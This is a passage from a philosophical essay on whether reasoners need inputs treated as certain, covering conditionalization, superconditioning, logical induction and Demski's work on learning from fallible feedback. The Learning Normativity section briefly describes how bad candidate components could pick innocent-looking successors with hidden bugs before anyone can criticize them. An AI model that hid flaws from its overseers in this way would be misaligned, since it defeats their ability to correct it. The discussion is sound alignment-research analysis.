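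The second premise seems to conflict with Richard Jeffrey's view that rational agents don't need a formula for changing their minds. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski's fictional defender of conditionalization replies that some mechanism in the brain produces each update, whether or not the person knows what it is. The Jeffrey character repeats his answer to the Dutch book argument, that only predictable updates have to follow conditionalization, but the second premise requires only that the mechanism exist.

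The third premise is true but weaker than it may appear, because a value that goes unchecked in one step can be questioned in the next. Suppose three processors compare results every second, and any two of them can shut out the third. Each processor has to use the others' messages as they arrive, but none of the three is permanently exempt from checking. Every step uses something unchecked, but it need not be the same thing each time, so the argument does not establish that any one part of the system always goes unchecked.

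### Using a value without believing anything about it

The main objection is to the fifth step. A pocket calculator that adds 2 to whatever number someone enters uses that number, but it has no belief about which keys the person pressed. If a key sticks, the calculator displays the wrong sum without having a false belief about which keys the person pressed.

A robot can use a value in the same way and still have credences about other things. Suppose it has propositions about the corridor and the register but none about its memory, and that one copy in a thousand from register to memory is wrong. When the memory holds a 1, the software multiplies the odds that the register held a 1 by 999. The robot's credence that the register held a 1 rises from 0.186 to about 0.996, so it would pay $99.60 for a ticket worth $100 if the register did hold a 1. It has no price for a ticket on what its memory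 holds, because it has no proposition about that. The software uses the 1 without checking it, but the robot is not certain of any contingent claim.

Someone who accepts the fifth step could reply that this robot behaves exactly like one that is certain its memory holds a 1. The two robots do have the same credences about the corridor and the register, but they can respond differently to later evidence. If a technician reports that the memory was faulty, only the robot with a proposition about its memory can connect the report with what it read there. Lacking a belief about its memory saves the other robot from a false certainty but doesn't protect it from a faulty memory.

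### The engineer's boundary

Demski continued his dialogue in the discussion below the essay, where the defender of conditionalization argues as an engineer. He grants that a designer can treat a camera's output as uncertain evidence about the light, and the bits that arrive as uncertain evidence about the camera's output. But at some point the bits enter the main system, which he thinks should treat them as certain from then on. Hardware inside the main system can fail too, but he considers it intractable for the system to reason about such failures. He would leave them to a lower level, for example by running each computation on separate pieces of hardware and comparing the results.

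In the robot, the lower level might store three copies of each bit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. The reasoning software doesn't need any information about the three copies.

The Jeffrey character answers that the checking is then part of what makes the system rational. He also suggests a more flexible arrangement, in which every result has a degree of confidence and the system repeats a computation when a lot depends on it. A majority vote treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous result. If the robot weighed the copies instead, two 1s and a 0 would multiply the odds that the register held a 1 by 999, and three 1s would multiply them by about a billion. If the copies disagreed when the robot was at the top of a staircase, it could wait for a fourth.

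Both arrangements depend on the copies failing independently. If a bug in a shared copying routine corrupts all three in the same way, both give the wrong answer, and the weighted calculation assigns that answer very high confidence.

The engineer's best point is that a camera supplies uncertain evidence, in the form of likelihood ratios, only if somebody designs it to. In that case, the camera is where the system turns signals into evidence, so the boundary has moved but still exists. The Jeffrey character accepts this and denies only that the system has to represent the boundary with a special class of sensory propositions. He would let a teacher supply uncertain evidence about anything, including how to think about a problem.

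Demski likes the idea of removing the boundary, but he admitted in the same discussion that he had not seen Jeffrey show how to do without one. A commenter thought it couldn't be done, because the machinery that performs a Bayesian update has to begin somewhere. The commenter argued that if noise corrupts the message after that point, the machinery is no longer a Bayesian updater. This may be true by definition, but then it is an open question whether any physical machine is a Bayesian updater.

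### Infallible for one part of a system

In an online discussion of whether people can be wrong about how things seem to them, a participant called Slider proposed that infallibility is relative to a subsystem. On this view, each part of the brain has direct knowledge of the signals at its own interfaces and only indirect knowledge of what happens elsewhere. When someone reads, one part recognizes letters and another assembles them into words. The word part inherits the letter part's mistakes, but it has to respond differently to "u" and "f", and Slider argued that it could not work without solid signals. The arrival of "u" would then be infallible for the word part, but fallible evidence for any part that didn't receive it directly.

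Another participant suspected that some part of any reasonable agent has to be Cartesian, but saw no way to justify certainty in inputs. This participant replied that describing a neuron's state as the neuron's knowledge of itself only renames the state. Even if a sensation could be certain of itself, that would not make the person certain of having it.

The reply seems right about knowledge. The word part can't be wrong about having received "u", but only because receiving "u" is the same thing as being put into the state that "u" produces. A light switch is infallible about its own position in the same sense. Slider's proposal is more useful as an account of how small a Cartesian part can be. Suppose a 1 in memory makes the robot's brake controller stop the wheels at once. The controller can't check the 1, but a moment later the planning software can compare it with the map and other readings,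 conclude that it was probably a false alarm, and release the brake, so no signal has to be beyond doubt for the robot as a whole.

### Can every update be a hidden certainty?

A defender of certain inputs might say that an agent who seems to learn from uncertain evidence has really become certain of something that nobody has identified. *Radical Probabilism* gives a sympathetic version of this idea, using the example of a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on every sensation. Anyone who discusses only a few topics with this roommate will see the roommate's credences change without learning all the reasons. Jeffrey's less orderly updates might be how conditionalization looks to someone who sees only part of an agent's beliefs and evidence.

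Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, worked out exactly when one can tell such a story about a change in credences. Their result is known as superconditioning. Take a list of possibilities w, with an old and a new credence for each. One can add an extra event E to the agent's probability space, so that conditionalizing on E produces exactly the new credences, if and only if there is some number B such that for every w

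new(w) ≤ B · old(w)

The condition is necessary because conditionalizing on an event of probability p never multiplies a credence by more than 1/p. It is sufficient because new(w) / (B · old(w)) is never more than 1, so one can set the probability of E given w to that value.

Suppose someone looks at a cloth in dim light, and her credence that it is green rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Her credence in green doubles and her credence in the other colours falls, so B can be 2. The probability of E is then 0.6 / (2 × 0.3) = 1 if the cloth is green, and 0.4 / (2 × 0.7) = 2/7 if it isn't.

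| | E | Not E |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not green | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Conditionalizing on E removes the right-hand column and leaves a credence of 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, in green.

With finitely many possibilities, the condition rules out only changes that raise a credence from 0. With infinitely many, a change can violate it even if no credence rises from 0. Suppose the robot's credences about the distance to the next obstacle start at 2/3 for one metre and shrink to a third with each further metre. They then change to start at 1/2 and halve with each further metre. The new credence is about 29 times the old one at ten metres and about 1,700 times at twenty. This ratio grows without limit, so no event of positive probability could produce the change.

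The theorem shows that one can represent almost any change in credences as the learning of something certain, but not that the agent actually learned anything certain. A pill that scrambled the woman's credences would also satisfy the condition, provided it raised none of them from 0, even though she would have learned nothing.

The extra event is also not unique. If B is 4 instead of 2, the probability of E is 1/2 given green and 1/7 otherwise, and conditionalizing on E again gives 0.6. Both versions fit her actual change of mind, but they differ in what would have happened without E. She would have ruled out green altogether in the first version, while her credence in green would have fallen to 0.2 in the second.

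Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends the result from a single change to a whole set of credences an agent might adopt. He proves that a conditioning model can represent the set if and only if the old and new credences satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, which ties present credences to the ones an agent expects to have later. This condition is stricter than Diaconis and Zabell's. Suppose the woman is sure to end up with credence 0.6 or 0.5 in green. Each change on its own satisfies their condition. But any average of 0.6 and 0.5 is above her present 0.3, so the two credences could not come from conditioning on two events of which exactly one must happen. Huttegger's condition excludes some kinds of bad thinking, but an agent can meet it without any hidden event having occurred.

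Brian Skyrms's construction, by contrast, specifies the event. The woman conditionalizes on "my new credence in green is 0.6". For this to give the same result as Jeffrey conditionalization, two things have to hold:

- Her old credence in green, given that her new credence will be x, is x.
- Given the colour of the cloth, her new credence has no further bearing on other questions, such as whether the cloth will sell.

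Suppose her credence in a sale is 0.6 if the cloth is green and 0.3 if it isn't. Conditionalizing on the claim about her own credence gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, the same result as Jeffrey's rule.

Unlike the bare event E, the statement that an agent has a particular credence is a definite claim about her mind, so it can be false. For example, a faulty monitor might report a robot's credence as 0.9 when it is 0.6. Demski also objects to turning every uncertain update into an event. The agent must work out how much to change her credence before she can say which event occurred, so Bayes's rule no longer calculates anything.

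The first condition is also too strong for some claims. Let C be the claim "tomorrow my credence in C will be below 0.5". Given that tomorrow's credence in C will be 0.7, C is false, so the agent should give it credence 0 instead of 0.7. According to *Radical Probabilism*, logical induction uses a slightly weaker condition in cases where the first one fails.

### A reasoner that trusts its theorem prover

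Logical induction looks like a promising counterexample to the argument, because it describes a reasoner that changes its credences without conditionalizing. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats credences in mathematical sentences as market prices that change from day to day. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

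Demski has explained why these updates don't fit the usual pattern. One trader might sell every claim priced at 90% because such claims have come true less often than that, while others push the same prices in different directions. The new prices are a fixed point, where all these pressures balance. There can be more than one fixed point, so the pressures alone don't determine the update. One can still invent evidence that would produce the update, but Demski thinks this evidence is "sorta pulled from nowhere".

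But the criterion applies only relative to a deductive process, a stream of sentences that a theorem prover lists as proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes this process as a prover for some "trusted" logical theory. The stream determines which traders count as winning. Suppose a bug makes the prover list "91 is prime". Traders can profit by buying that sentence while its price is low, so the price climbs towards 1. If the prover later lists a proof that 91 is 7 times 13, no consistent possibility remains for judging the traders, and the criterion gives no guidance.

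The main theorem states that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of credences satisfies the logical induction criterion. It applies to any such process because it doesn't depend on whether the process's outputs deserve trust. Logical induction therefore gives up conditionalization but keeps a Cartesian part.

Demski's idea of treating sources of evidence as traders could weaken the stream's authority. He thinks giving the prover unlimited money is harmless because it never reverses a verdict on a sentence, but two traders with unlimited money would be a problem if they disagreed. A prover with limited money could lose its influence. Even then, the market would carry out each day's orders as received, including any that a fault had altered.

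Demski adds that a logical inductor eventually trusts its own later credences only as the mathematics defines them. It has no similar reason to trust what its computer produces tomorrow, because a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation.

### Feedback without a trusted level

Demski has also tried to describe a learner that doesn't have to treat any input as final. *Learning Normativity* is about systems that learn from people what the systems should do, when every kind of feedback is sometimes wrong. His main example is a child learning a language. Adults make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints, and the grammar rules teachers can state have exceptions, yet nearly every child learns to tell correct usage from errors.

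Jeffrey's rule and likelihood ratios allow a teacher to give such a learner uncertain evidence. Demski also wants the learner to be able to reinterpret feedback. Suppose a technician labels the robot's readings, and a label is right 99% of the time in the morning but only 60% of the time just before lunch. A morning label of "obstacle" should raise the robot's credence in an obstacle from 0.1 to about 0.92, but a label from just before lunch should raise it only to about 0.14. The robot may discover this pattern only after months of labels. It can then correct its old conclusions if it kept the labels and their times, but not if it kept only the resulting credences. Demski's later *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* makes the same distinction between uncertainty that teachers can express and systematic biases that call for reinterpretation.

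If one module interprets the technician's labels, another has to correct that module's mistakes, which could lead to an infinite regress. Demski's answer is whole-process feedback. He wants a single learner that can take criticism of any part of its own reasoning, with no separate level that judges the others but can't be judged itself.

Demski's first design builds on quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of a range of mostly safe options, instead of taking the option with the highest score. In his design, each option is a bundle containing an output, a scoring rule, a range of safe options and a cut-off such as one tenth. The system uses the last three to choose further bundles. Demski looks for a mixture of bundles that another round of choosing would leave unchanged. Criticism of an output, a scoring rule or a way of judging scoring rules can then be treated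 as evidence about bundles.

He acknowledges two weaknesses. First, someone has to translate each piece of feedback into an update about bundles, and that update is "fixed forever", even if the system later learns a better way to interpret such feedback. Second, the starting mixture could contain bad bundles that select innocent-looking successors with hidden bugs and are gone before anyone can criticize them. A trainer could remove particular bad bundles from the start, but the system wouldn't learn anything general from this, because no earlier choice had put them there.

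A commenter suggested that the system could treat its own source code as a message from its programmers. It might then recognize an error in the code as something they hadn't meant. Demski objected that the system would begin with a fixed model of how people communicate and might never get beyond it, and the commenter largely agreed. The system would also have to run the code to read it.

Neither these difficulties nor the four-step argument rules out whole-process feedback. The argument is compatible with a system that uses each piece of feedback unchecked at first and criticizes it later. So far, though, Demski's own attempt has an update the system can't reinterpret and a starting point it can hardly criticize.

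### Is the boundary in the machine or in the description?

All this assumes that there is a fact about which events are a system's inputs and whether it has beliefs about them. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when a physical system counts as a reasoner at all. They define a machine as a set of states, a set of inputs, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each input. An interpretation adds a model of some hidden part of the world and assigns each machine state a belief about that part. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes's rule requires.

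One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the counts of two kinds of observation. The robot could have such a counter, which goes up by one for each 1 and down by one for each 0 while the robot faces the same stretch of corridor. The counter has at least two consistent interpretations.

| Counter | Credence in an obstacle if the prior is 0.1 and the sensor errs 10% of the time | Credence if the prior is 0.5 and the sensor errs a third of the time |
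|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.012 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each 1 multiplies the odds by 9 in the first column of credences and by 2 in the second, as Bayes's rule requires in each case. Nothing in the counter's workings favours either column. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct, though its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. The beliefs can also be consistent without matching the world, because consistency depends only on what happens inside the machine.

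Every interpretation of this kind conditions on the input, and the definition fixes the set of inputs before anyone asks what the machine believes. Certainty about inputs is therefore part of the framework. An observer still has to decide where the machine begins, and the counter shows that this choice matters. Suppose the observer draws the boundary outside the cable, which flips 1% of bits, so that the input is the bit the sensor sent. From 0, an input of 1 usually takes the counter to 1 but occasionally takes it to −1. Bayes's rule allows only one new belief after a given input, so 1 and −1 have to stand for the same belief, as do 2 and 0, and so on. The counter then can't stand for anything learned about the obstacle. If the observer instead draws the boundary inside the cable, the input is the bit that arrives, and both columns of the table are consistent again.

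The fault's rarity makes no difference. Virgo and colleagues show that consistency in a finite machine depends on which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. If some fault could take the machine from any state to any other under every input, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones in which the machine never learns anything. A stray particle that can flip any bit of memory may well put a real robot in this position. Taken strictly, the commenter's remark about noise would mean that such a robot isn't a Bayesian updater, no matter where one draws the boundary. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for systems that follow Bayes's rule only approximately, which would suit real hardware better.

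Even a thermostat can count as having beliefs on a related definition. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, consider systems that keep something within bounds, such as a room's temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on its sensory input. A belief here is a set of states that the system treats as possible, and it may be trivial. Different observers can choose different goals and, to some extent, different beliefs for the same system, but its actual behaviour has to make the interpretation possible.

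This further weakens the fifth step. The four-step argument concerns physical facts, such as the fact that the thermostat's switch responds to its sensor without a prior check. Whether the thermostat is therefore certain of a proposition, and of which one, depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it.

In AI agents built on language models, engineers choose the boundary. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) locates it between the trained model and the runtime, the surrounding software that assembles prompts, stores memories, enforces permissions and operates tools such as a search engine. The model writes a request, and the runtime carries it out and adds the result, as an observation, to the text the model reads next. The model can write that a search result looks wrong, but it computes those words from the text exactly as the runtime supplied it.
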